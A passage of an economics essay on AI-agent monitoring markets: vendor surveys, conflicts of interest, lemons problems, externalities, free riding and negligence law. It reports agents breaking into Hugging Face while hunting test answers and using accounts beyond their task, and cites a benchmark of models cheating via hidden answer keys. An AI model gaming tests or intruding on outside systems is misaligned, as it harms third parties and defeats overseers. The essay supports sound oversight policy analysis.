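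Bundling should widen monitoring coverage. Microsoft licenses Agent 365 by the user, so a company pays no more for the licence when it adds agents, whereas per-agent pricing would give it a reason to leave some out. It is less certain how thorough the monitoring will be. Microsoft applies basic functions, such as a registry of agents and an identity for each, to its own and its partners' agents, but its more advanced functions "may vary in depth or availability" depending on the type of agent and how closely it is integrated. A company could therefore have all its agents in the registry but be able to stop only some of them.

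A cheap bundle also makes better detectors harder to sell. Suppose the bundled monitor catches 35% of the 20 serious failures in the example and a specialist's product catches 60%. The specialist's product would prevent 12 failures, worth $240,000, at a company with no monitor. It would prevent five more, worth $100,000, at a company that already has the bundle, and would add a second set of alerts to review.

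Many companies are also trying to use fewer tools. New Relic's *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025), based on a survey of 1,700 IT and engineering staff, found that organisations used an average of 4.4 observability tools, 27% fewer than two years before, and that 52% planned to consolidate onto unified platforms. In Splunk's survey a year later, 67% of respondents already used a single platform, according to IT-Online. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both companies sell such platforms, but both surveys suggest that a new specialist vendor may struggle to find customers.

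### Suppliers that monitor their own products

A company that both sells and monitors an agent decides how sensitive the alarm should be. Every alarm makes its agent look slower or less reliable, while a missed failure may never be noticed. After an accident, the same company may hold the trace that would show it was at fault.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a version of this problem, because businesses that used Promptfoo as an outside check on OpenAI's models will now be using OpenAI's own product. Promptfoo began as an open-source project, and its users came to include Fortune 500 companies, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. It mainly tests systems before release and doesn't monitor them in use. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would integrate the technology into Frontier.

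Tech Policy Press cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen was a separate company, but it was compromised because Enron paid it. A specialist monitoring company that depends on a deployer's subscription also has some reason not to embarrass that deployer, so replacing a bundled monitor with an outside one doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

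There is still a reasonable case for letting suppliers do the monitoring. A model developer can use the probes described above that take little compute, which outsiders usually can't. Anthropic also published its own monitor's 17% miss rate, which a company hiding bad results probably wouldn't do. For high-stakes agents, it might be sensible for the supplier's monitor to block actions in real time while somebody else checks a sample of the traces.

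### How many companies monitor their agents

The best-known figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell monitoring or related tools. New Relic's 2026 survey, reported by Under30CEO, asked IT and engineering staff worldwide whether they monitor "agentic systems". Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, asked senior technology leaders about their agents in April and again in October. Splunk and Monte Carlo asked about particular abilities. Dynatrace surveyed large companies already working on agents. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* reports the results, and APMdigest describes the sample.

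| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 2026 | 2,575 worldwide | 44% monitor agentic systems |
| New Relic, finance only | 2026 | 278 of the above | 38% monitor agentic systems |
| Gravitee | October 2026 | 900 in the US and UK | 57% of agents monitored and secured |
| Splunk | Published October 2026 | 2,050 in ten countries | 58% can monitor effectively for hallucinations (invented answers) |
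| Monte Carlo | Early 2026 | 260 at firms with 1,000 or more staff | 47% of the 165 who build agents can easily trace a failure from end to end |
| Dynatrace | November–December 2025 | 919 leaders at firms with revenue of $100 million or more | Nearly 70% use observability tools when implementing agents |

These percentages measure different things. New Relic counts organisations, even if they monitor only a few of their agents, while Gravitee counts individual agents. Dynatrace counts the use of tools, which may mean only keeping logs.

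Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Elastic asked organisations about observability for the language-model applications they build themselves. Only 8% had finished setting it up, while 36% were working on it and 41% had plans but had not started. The survey could be reported as showing 8% adoption if only finished setups count, or 85% if work in progress and plans count too.

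The monitoring rate also depends on whether organisations without agents are counted. In New Relic's finance sample, 38% of firms monitor their agents and 22% run agents with no monitoring. If the other 40% have no agents, then 63% of firms with agents monitor them.

New Relic's respondents expect monitoring to grow rapidly, with 77% of the full sample and 75% of those in finance expecting to monitor agentic systems within a year. Gravitee's results give reason for doubt. Between its two surveys, the share of agents monitored and secured went from 56% to 57%, which could be sampling error, while the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%. A company that went from 100 agents to 200 at those rates would have gone from 44 unmonitored agents to 86. New Relic's forecast and Gravitee's trend could both hold if nearly every company starts monitoring some agents while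 the number of agents grows faster than coverage.

The surveys include limited evidence on whether companies can stop a misbehaving agent, and their results conflict. Gravitee found that only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Monte Carlo found that 36% couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes, which suggests that most of the others could. This may be partly because revoking an agent's access across a whole company is harder than switching off a system one built oneself. But that can't easily explain a tenfold difference, so neither figure deserves much weight alone.

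Survey answers also vary with the respondent's role. In Monte Carlo's sample, 62% of engineering leaders reported having automated rollbacks or kill switches, compared with 52% of the people who build and run the agents. Among senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half had discovered an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about. The builders' answers are probably more accurate. Of the builders, 52% learn of problems through customer complaints, so any monitoring they have is performing poorly.

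These surveys show that people who work with agents think monitoring matters, and they give some idea of the obstacles. In Splunk's survey, 87% of respondents called monitoring AI a priority for their organisation, but 54% had no clear business outcome tied to it. For 42%, the main difficulty was that a different team was responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. None of the surveys measured how many failures a company's monitor catches.

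Some companies rely on people instead. In Dynatrace's survey, people still checked more than two thirds of agents' decisions. A later result suggests that companies have become warier of dropping such checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of companies with autonomous agents in August 2026 allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Companies rarely change their engineering plans that fast, so some of the drop is probably due to differences in who answered each month.

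### What agent providers disclose

One source of evidence, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), had no funding from monitoring companies. It documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It is the latest edition of the index and the source of the Cambridge finding about missing safety documents. The team used public documents and letters to the companies to record 45 facts about each agent, including what users can see of a run and whether they can stop it.

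Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Ways to stop an agent are somewhat better documented. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act on their own have none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A manager who would have to halt forty working agents to stop one suspicious one may well wait for more evidence.

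Providers also leave much of the work of setting up safeguards to their customers. For seven of the 13 business platforms, providers describe guardrails the customer can set up but no sandboxing or other containment. On HubSpot's platform, agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so a control that a company built but never documented would be missing from their count. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index also leaves out specialised and internal agents, which would include the bank's onboarding agent. Even so, poor documentation is itself a problem for deployers, who have to decide what to buy using much the same public information.

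### Why buyers may not pay for good detection

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars. A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only the bad cars, or "lemons", are left on the market.

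Monitors fit this pattern fairly well. For the company in the worked example, a monitor that catches 60% of failures is worth up to $120,000 a year after logging, computation and review. A weaker monitor that catches 35%, with the same running costs and false alarms, prevents seven failures instead of 12 and is worth only $20,000. Suppose the supplier of the better monitor must charge at least $80,000 to cover its costs.

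Suppose a good monitor is worth $120,000 to buyers and its supplier can't sell it for less than $80,000, while a weak monitor is worth $20,000. If buyers could tell the two apart, the good monitor would sell for between $80,000 and $120,000. If they can't, and half the products on sale are good, they will pay at most the average value of $70,000. The supplier of the good monitor then leaves the market, and buyers, realizing that only weak monitors remain, pay no more than $20,000. The good monitor stays on the market only if at least 60% of the products on sale are good, because the average value then reaches $80,000.

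Companies would eventually correct this through experience if failures were frequent and visible. A company that had 20 failures in a year and heard about all of them could usually tell whether its monitor had caught 12 or seven. A company a tenth of the size would have only two failures to judge by. Many failures are also never discovered. For example, an applicant whom the bank's agent wrongly rejects may go to another bank.

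Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes a similar problem for AI systems in general: vendors can't credibly separate good systems from weak ones, and buyers have no independent reason to believe the vendors' promises. Resaro sells independent checks, so it has an interest in saying this, but the sales material for monitors supports it. Fiddler, for example, advertises that its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to a request, which customers can easily verify, unlike the share of failures the filters catch.

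Akerlof's theory doesn't fit this market perfectly, because it assumes that sellers know how good their product is, which is doubtful for monitors. The simple monitor discussed earlier did far better on a coding agent's runs than on a customer-service test, and no supplier could have told a new customer which result to expect. Companies also buy monitoring tools for debugging and cost control, and they can judge how well the tools do those jobs, so this market won't disappear as Akerlof's might. It is more likely to become a large market for tools that log well and detect poorly. Gravitee's figures are consistent with that, since 57% of agents are monitored and secured but only one organisation in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. However, immature products and hurried deployment would explain those figures equally well.

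### What could make quality visible

A common format for traces would help buyers compare monitors. A deployer could replay last year's runs through two competing monitors and count how many known failures each one catches. It could also switch suppliers without rebuilding its agents. Many suppliers are moving towards one such format, OpenTelemetry. Arize bases its traces on it, and Snowflake is building an agent product that accepts traces from frameworks by LangChain, Anthropic and OpenAI.

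The shared format for records isn't settled yet, and Snowflake itself describes OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI as emerging. To save money, companies also discard many traces, including some they would need for the comparison. And a shared format doesn't let an outside monitor hold back an action.

Independent benchmarks of monitors would spare each buyer this work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has published CheatBench, which measures how often AI models take illegitimate shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports scores from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A deployer could use these scores to decide how closely to watch an agent, but they don't rate monitors. A comparable ranking of monitors would have to cover many kinds of work, because the same detector's results vary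 widely from one task to another. Suppliers could also tune their products to a public test.

Contracts could hold suppliers to their claims. In *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, Parker and McKinney (2026) ask what a supplier's promise of "continuous monitoring" means if an agent can interfere with the systems meant to detect its behaviour. A useful clause would need to specify, for example, which actions the monitor can block, how quickly it must alert someone and how long the supplier keeps the traces.

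A refund guarantee can separate good suppliers from bad ones when the buyer can't tell them apart. Suppose a supplier in the example charges $100,000 and returns all of it if the monitor catches fewer than half of the year's 20 failures. If each failure is independent, the monitor that catches 60% on average falls short about one year in eight, so its supplier can expect to keep about $87,000, which covers its $80,000 cost. The weak monitor would meet the threshold only about one year in eight, so its supplier would keep about $12,000 on average and would earn more by selling it honestly for $20,000.

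This works only if both sides can agree on what counts as a failure and find out which failures the monitor missed. Planting failures would solve part of that problem, since the deployer knows how many it planted. Big customers are in the best position to insist on such tests. They can also require their suppliers to use monitoring, and governments can do the same through purchasing rules.

The last possible remedy is assurance, in which an outside expert examines a system and vouches for it. Certification schemes for agents, such as AIUC-1, are one example. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for examining both how a company builds an AI system and what results the system produces. They chose third-party assessors to prevent conflicts of interest. An assessor could plant failures, measure how many a monitor catches and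 publish the result for all buyers. But somebody has to pay the assessor, and that can create a conflict of interest, as it did for Arthur Andersen. Buyers who can't judge a monitor may also be unable to judge an assessor.

Few companies have asked for AI assurance so far. Partnership on AI and Britain's National Physical Laboratory held a workshop on the subject in Glasgow in March 2026. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Most assurance work happens before a system is deployed, and assurers told the organisers that monitoring after deployment was the service customers requested least. This is a bad sign for using assurance to check monitoring tools, because a monitor's quality shows mainly once the agent is in use.

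Partnership on AI attributes the weak demand to unclear regulation, limited awareness of what assurers offer, worries about exposing confidential systems and poor knowledge of new risks. Its report *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that companies seek independent assurance because of regulation, liability or market expectations. In the workshop's poll on what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency through public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. People who sell assurance would profit from a law requiring it, so their vote is weak evidence that one is needed, but they are better placed to know what their customers ask for.

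## Harm to outsiders and the temptation to free ride

A company that could judge every monitor perfectly might still buy too little monitoring, because it would pay the full cost but receive only part of the benefit. Other benefits go to strangers its agents would otherwise have harmed, companies whose systems connect with its own, and anyone who can learn from its failures. The company misses out on each of these benefits for a different reason, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

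### External harm

Suppose each serious failure at the company with a million agent runs and 20 such failures a year costs outsiders $60,000, on top of the $20,000 it costs the company. The monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate still costs $345,000 a year and prevents 12 failures.

| | Saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $240,000 | $345,000 | −$105,000 |
| Outsiders | $720,000 | $0 | $720,000 |
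| Everyone together | $960,000 | $345,000 | $615,000 |

The monitor would save almost three times what it costs, but three quarters of those savings would go to people outside the company. The company's own share would be less than the cost, so it turns the monitor down.

External harm also affects how many false alarms the company will tolerate. If the monitor catches 60% of failures, the company breaks even with false alarms on 1.3% of runs, while the company and outsiders combined break even at 6.1%. Between those rates, the company would switch off a monitor that is worth keeping once outsiders are counted.

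Monitoring only the riskiest runs narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The company would monitor the 50,000 runs that can move money. It wouldn't extend the better monitor to the other 950,000, because that would cost $114,000 and save the company only $48,000. If outsiders also lose $60,000 in each failure, the extension would save $192,000 in total, which is more than it costs.

Fewer alarms can still be better. In the example, adding the second check from Claude Code's auto mode let through two more failures but saved about $1.2 million in review. At $80,000 each, those failures would cost everyone combined about $166,000, so the check is still worth using.

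Changing the company's decision also doesn't require full compensation. If preventing a failure were worth another $8,750 to the company, about 15% of the outsiders' loss, it would break even on the monitor it now refuses. A more expensive monitor would require a larger share, but weak incentives can sometimes be enough.

A company that ignores outsiders' losses may also use agents too much. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for security breaches. A breach that costs the company L costs the company and outsiders (1 + *e*) × L in total, where *e* is the outsiders' loss as a multiple of the company's. In the example, *e* is 3. Suppose the agent earns $1 million a year before any losses from failures. Without a monitor, the company keeps $600,000 and outsiders lose $1.2 million. With the monitor, the company keeps $495,000 and outsiders lose $480,000. Running the agent benefits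 society overall only with the monitor, but the company earns more without it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure that ability.

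Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement, with staff working around the clock. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

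The disclosure doesn't estimate the damage in dollars. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later called for a response that included $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Because that figure was a request, it is little guide to what the break-in cost.

OpenAI controlled how closely the test was monitored, while Hugging Face had no say and had to do its own detecting. In an interview for Forlini (2026), *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI*, Delangue said that constantly checking agents' logs and traces "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since said that it needs to strengthen monitoring during internal testing, among other things.

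This is a single case from a developer's laboratory, so it can't show how often deployers' agents harm outsiders. OpenAI also bore some of the costs itself. Its investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken this time from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed other research.

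### When protection depends on other companies

Suppose a retailer and a supplier let their agents exchange orders. Each has a database that a single failure would ruin, at a cost of $1 million. An unmonitored agent has a 20% chance each year of ruining its own company's database and a separate 20% chance of ruining the partner's. Monitoring costs $180,000 and prevents all failures by a company's own agent, but it can't detect failures coming from the partner's agent. The table gives each company's expected yearly cost.

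| | Supplier monitors | Supplier does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer monitors** | Retailer $180,000; supplier $180,000 | Retailer $380,000; supplier $200,000 |
| **Retailer does not** | Retailer $200,000; supplier $380,000 | Retailer $360,000; supplier $360,000 |

If the supplier monitors its agent, the retailer's own monitor removes a 20% chance of losing $1 million. That is worth $200,000, so the retailer buys it. If the supplier doesn't monitor, there is a 20% chance that its agent will ruin the retailer's database anyway, in which case the retailer's monitor saves nothing. That lowers the monitor's value to $160,000, and the retailer doesn't buy it. The supplier faces the same choice. Both companies monitoring and neither monitoring are therefore stable outcomes, but each company loses twice as much on average when neither monitors.

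*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) showed that identical companies face this same choice, in which either all protect themselves or none do, over a wide range of costs and risks. In some situations, a company's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected companies grows. With ten unmonitored partners like the supplier, the retailer's monitor would be worth only about $21,000.

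The economists' main example was airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. *You Only Die Once*, a follow-up paper (Heal and Kunreuther 2003), cites the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, in which the bomb was first loaded onto another airline's plane in Malta.

The title contains an important assumption, that the loss can happen only once. The retailer's monitor loses value because a ruined database can't be ruined again. The 20 routine failures in the earlier example add up, so preventing one is worth $20,000 whatever other companies do. Interdependence therefore matters most for losses such as bankruptcy or the leak of an entire customer file. It matters less if a company can check what its partners' agents send. Most airlines didn't do the equivalent, and Heal and Kunreuther believed only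 El Al screened bags from other carriers.

When a situation has two stable outcomes, a small payment can be enough to move companies from the worse one to the better one. If neither company monitors, the retailer would lose $20,000 by starting alone. Anyone who paid it slightly more than that could get it to start, and the supplier would then save $20,000 by following. Once both monitored, they would together save $360,000 a year, and the retailer would no longer need the payment.

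One large company can have the same effect on many smaller ones. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with one large airline and two small ones, in which a disaster costs 1,000 and security costs each small airline 85. While the large airline is unprotected, security is worth only 71.25 to a small one, so neither small airline buys it. Once the large airline invests, the value rises to 90 and both follow. If security cost one small airline 85 and the other 95, the first would follow the large airline, and the second would then follow the first, because security is worth 100 to an airline whose partners are all protected. Their later paper *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007) shows that the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest is also the cheapest to persuade.

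For agents, the obvious candidate to start the tipping is a large platform or customer that many companies' agents deal with. But tipping works only if a monitor would pay for itself once everyone else had one. The $345,000 monitor wouldn't, since it saves its buyer only $240,000 even if every partner is perfectly safe. Tipping also solves only a coordination problem between companies, so it doesn't make them account for the identity-theft victim's losses.

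Companies also find it harder to coordinate when they don't know whose agents they are dealing with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Like companies in the second setting, the retailer and supplier could write monitoring into a contract, but on the open internet there may be nobody to sign one with. Reid and colleagues identify some gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

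Companies that never communicate may still share a risk if their agents use the same underlying model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, model such a population of agents. They find that when failures can spread, each company underinvests in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the company's reach into the rest of the system. Their numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the size of the shortfall.

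They also conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention where harm is irreversible, so they favour limiting dependence on any one model. They assume that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. But a monitor that holds payments until they pass a check can stop a bad payment, provided it recognises it as bad. Their argument is strongest against monitors that only observe, and against failures that every monitor would miss for the same reason.

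### Incident reports, detection methods and common formats

Some of the work that monitoring requires benefits everyone once it is done. If one bank reports how its agent failed, any number of other banks can use the report to help prevent the same failure. Each bank therefore has an incentive to rely on the others' reports instead of writing its own.

How much harm free riding does depends on how the contributions combine. The economist Hal Varian describes three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrates them with the walls of a city.

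In the *total-effort* case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. Incident reports roughly fit this case because each new report adds to the pool. Varian shows that the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free rides. That participant stops when another dollar of effort would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, regardless of how much the others would gain.

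Suppose companies share a library of known agent failures, and another dollar spent on it is worth $100,000 ÷ *X* to each company, where *X* is the total already spent. A company paying alone stops at $100,000, because beyond that each dollar returns less than a dollar to it. For ten companies together, another dollar is worth $1 million ÷ *X*, so the best total is $1 million. For 100 companies the best total is $10 million, but the company that pays still stops at $100,000. Free riding is therefore worst when many companies could benefit and none of them gains much individually.

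In the *best-shot* case, only the largest contribution matters, as when a city has several walls and the highest one protects it. Published detection methods are often like this, because companies can adopt the best detector and ignore the rest. The temptation to free ride is just as strong as in the total-effort case, but one well-funded developer could build a detector for everyone. However, the company that wants the detector most may not be the one that could build it most cheaply. A bank, for example, might have more to gain than a model developer but need to spend far more for the same result.

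In the *weakest-link* case, safety depends on the smallest contribution. A trace that passes through a model developer, an agent provider and a deployer is similar, because a gap in any one company's records can make the whole run impossible to reconstruct. Common formats help only if all three use them. No company can free ride, since good records at one don't make up for missing records at another. If the companies are identical, they can reach the socially best level of record-keeping on their own, although they may settle on a lower one if each expects little from the others. If they differ, the company with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and adding companies tends to make matters worse.

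According to Varian, fining the company that can prevent failures at the lowest cost corrects the total-effort case, but the weakest-link case needs a required standard of care for each participant. For agents, this suggests paying for a shared incident database but setting minimum requirements for traces.

Incident reports can also embarrass the company that writes them or help someone sue it. But the information can be useful to others. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing similar things, according to Forlini.

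METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, and several senators supported him. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

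### What practitioners told NIST

The theory predicts that companies will give low priority to monitoring that mainly benefits others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected some evidence on this from practitioners in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted quotations from the workshops by type of monitoring and type of obstacle.

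Competitive pressure was one obstacle. Participants described a culture of moving fast even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and one complained that AI makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. Another observed that customers who don't want monitoring have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature. This is an example of the external-harm problem, since monitoring mostly protects people other than the customer.

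Rao and colleagues also found that sharing information had low priority. Participants reported that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that some of those involved gain by withholding facts that would help society but be unfavourable to them. Even a willing company may not know where to send a report, because there is no central body to receive it and the existing incident databases each use their own criteria. Participants added that current efforts depend heavily on which incidents reach the news.

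Resources were another barrier. Several participants mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, particularly for long agent tasks and when a person has to be involved. They also had trouble hiring qualified people and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. Administrative work can also discourage monitoring. One participant described waiting months for permission to run studies that were exempt from full ethical review.

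The anonymous remarks that Rao and colleagues collected are good evidence that practitioners recognise these problems, but they can't show how common the problems are, because the researchers didn't survey companies or measure their spending. "Monitoring" in the report also covers any measurement after release, including field studies, and the workshops took place before many companies were using agents. Even so, the complaints about incentives are more informative than those in vendors' surveys, because NIST doesn't sell monitoring tools.

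### Why verification may fall further behind

The shortage could worsen as agents improve, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Among tasks that are cheap to automate, the paper places those that are affordable to verify in a "Safe Industrial Zone" and those that are too expensive to verify in a "Runaway Risk Zone".

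In their model, a company that has settled how much work to give its agents chooses an amount of verification *B* to minimise

C(*B*) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − *s*(*B*)) × *A*

C(*B*) is the cost of verification, *A* is the amount of work the agents do, and *s*(*B*) is the share of that work the company can verify. τ measures how well the agents' goals match people's, and ℓ is the price the company pays for unverified harm, whether through lawsuits, insurance, regulation or lost reputation. If ℓ is zero, everything after C(*B*) becomes zero and the company verifies as little as it can. The company verifies more when ℓ is higher or the agents do more work, and less when the agents' goals match people's more closely.

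The company in the example bears $20,000 of each $80,000 loss, so its ℓ is about a quarter of what it should be. Competition further weakens the incentive to monitor, because checking agents' work adds a cost that less careful rivals avoid.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to recognise bad work by doing junior jobs and agents are taking over those jobs. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Firms may also free ride by hiring reviewers whom their competitors have trained.

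The prediction fits the finding that reviewing alerts often costs more than the monitor's computation. Painter similarly told the senators that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But automated checking has become much cheaper, and in Claude Code most alarms now go back to the agent instead of to a person. Catalini and colleagues warn, however, that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots and create false confidence. This concern is serious when the checker and the agent are similar models, but much less so when the check is a fixed rule that an account can't open before an identity check. Verification will probably lag most in judging whether a decision was sensible or fair, since fixed rules don't help much there.

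The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how quickly the gap is growing. In the model, companies buy more verification if ℓ rises or the cost of verification falls, so the situation could improve without new laws.

### Reputation, customers and large developers

Companies have some reasons to consider outsiders' losses even if nobody forces them to. OpenAI was preparing to go public when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the share price. A company in that position could lose far more than the cost of a monitor.

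Reputation works less well when failures are hard to see or trace. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, didn't know who had attacked it. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that an agent made the mistake. In the worked example, the company needed another $8,750 per prevented failure to break even. If only one failure in ten became public, each public failure would have to cost it $87,500 in lost business. That is plausible for a well-known bank but less so for a small, little-known supplier.

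Repeat customers have more power than outsiders because they can leave or demand monitoring in the next contract. If an agent keeps damaging a business customer's records, the customer can make the provider bear much of the loss. This makes external harm a smaller problem between companies that trade regularly. But Hugging Face was not a customer of the test that harmed it, and a victim of identity theft may never have dealt with the bank.

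Industry bodies can help companies that would all gain from acting together. Kunreuther and Heal consider coordinating mechanisms as a possible remedy for interdependent risks, alongside insurance, liability, fines, inspections and regulation. An association could require members to monitor their agents, pool incident reports without naming the company, or maintain a common trace format. It would have less reason to make members pay for protecting outsiders, and companies that disliked its rules could stay out. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal made a similar objection to the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, which companies could stop honouring.

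The most promising exceptions to free riding are the few model developers large enough to gain from safety work even if everyone else benefits for free. Suppose a $10 million detection project would raise profits across the sector by $40 million. A developer with 30% of those profits would gain $12 million and could sensibly pay for the whole project. If 100 companies had 1% each, each would gain only $400,000. Large developers are therefore well placed to supply detection methods, and their choices can lead the companies that build on their models to follow.

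But a developer's share of the sector's profits doesn't account for losses to people outside the sector, and the developer often can't see what a deployer's agent did. It may also fear that a rival will get ahead while it spends time on safety. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after the break-in "at the cost of research velocity". Before July 2026, it hadn't watched its own test closely, even though it had as much to gain from public trust in agents as almost any company.

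## How liability rewards or discourages monitoring

A company may start to count outsiders' losses if it expects to pay them as damages. In the running example, the monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate costs $345,000 a year. It saves the company $240,000 and spares outsiders $720,000 of their $1.2 million in losses. The company gains from buying it once *f*, the fraction of outsiders' losses the company has to cover, exceeds about 15%.

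*f* can fall below this seemingly low threshold because the victim has to discover the harm and trace it to the company, bring a claim, and then win and collect. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time, *f* is 12.5% and the company still decides against the monitor.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The best-known test for it comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody aboard. Hand wrote that this depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of the precaution. The owner owes the precaution when

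*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually compare *B* with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. In the example, the monitor costs $345,000 and would prevent $720,000 in expected losses, so a company that went without it would be negligent.

The case for monitoring is much clearer for the 50,000 runs that can move money. Monitoring only those runs costs $17,250 and saves outsiders $576,000, or about $33 for every dollar spent.

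Courts seldom have numbers this clear. They would need estimates of how many failures a monitor would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised, and a company that never monitored its agents may have no data on either.

### The T.J. Hooper

Most companies that skip monitoring could say that many of their competitors skip it too. Judge Learned Hand dealt with that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The government was broadcasting weather forecasts twice a day, and other tugs on the route had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. If their captains had heard the evening forecast, they would probably have gone into port.

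The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and Hand found no general custom of doing so. The court still held the tugs unseaworthy, which made the owner liable. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but doesn't define it, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The precedent is a little weaker than its reputation because the trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, so a more cautious court could have reached the same result by relying on custom.

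A court could apply this reasoning to agent monitoring. The surveys described earlier suggest that roughly half of companies with agents monitor them in some way, which resembles the mixed practice Hand described. Checks on risky actions can be cheap and are easy to buy. Written guidance from bodies such as IMDA and Partnership on AI would help a claimant argue that a careful company would have known about monitoring.

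But a monitor that works well on one agent may be nearly useless on another, whereas a radio gave every tug the same forecast. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) adds that courts judging whether a company took reasonable care lack clear standards for developing and deploying AI.

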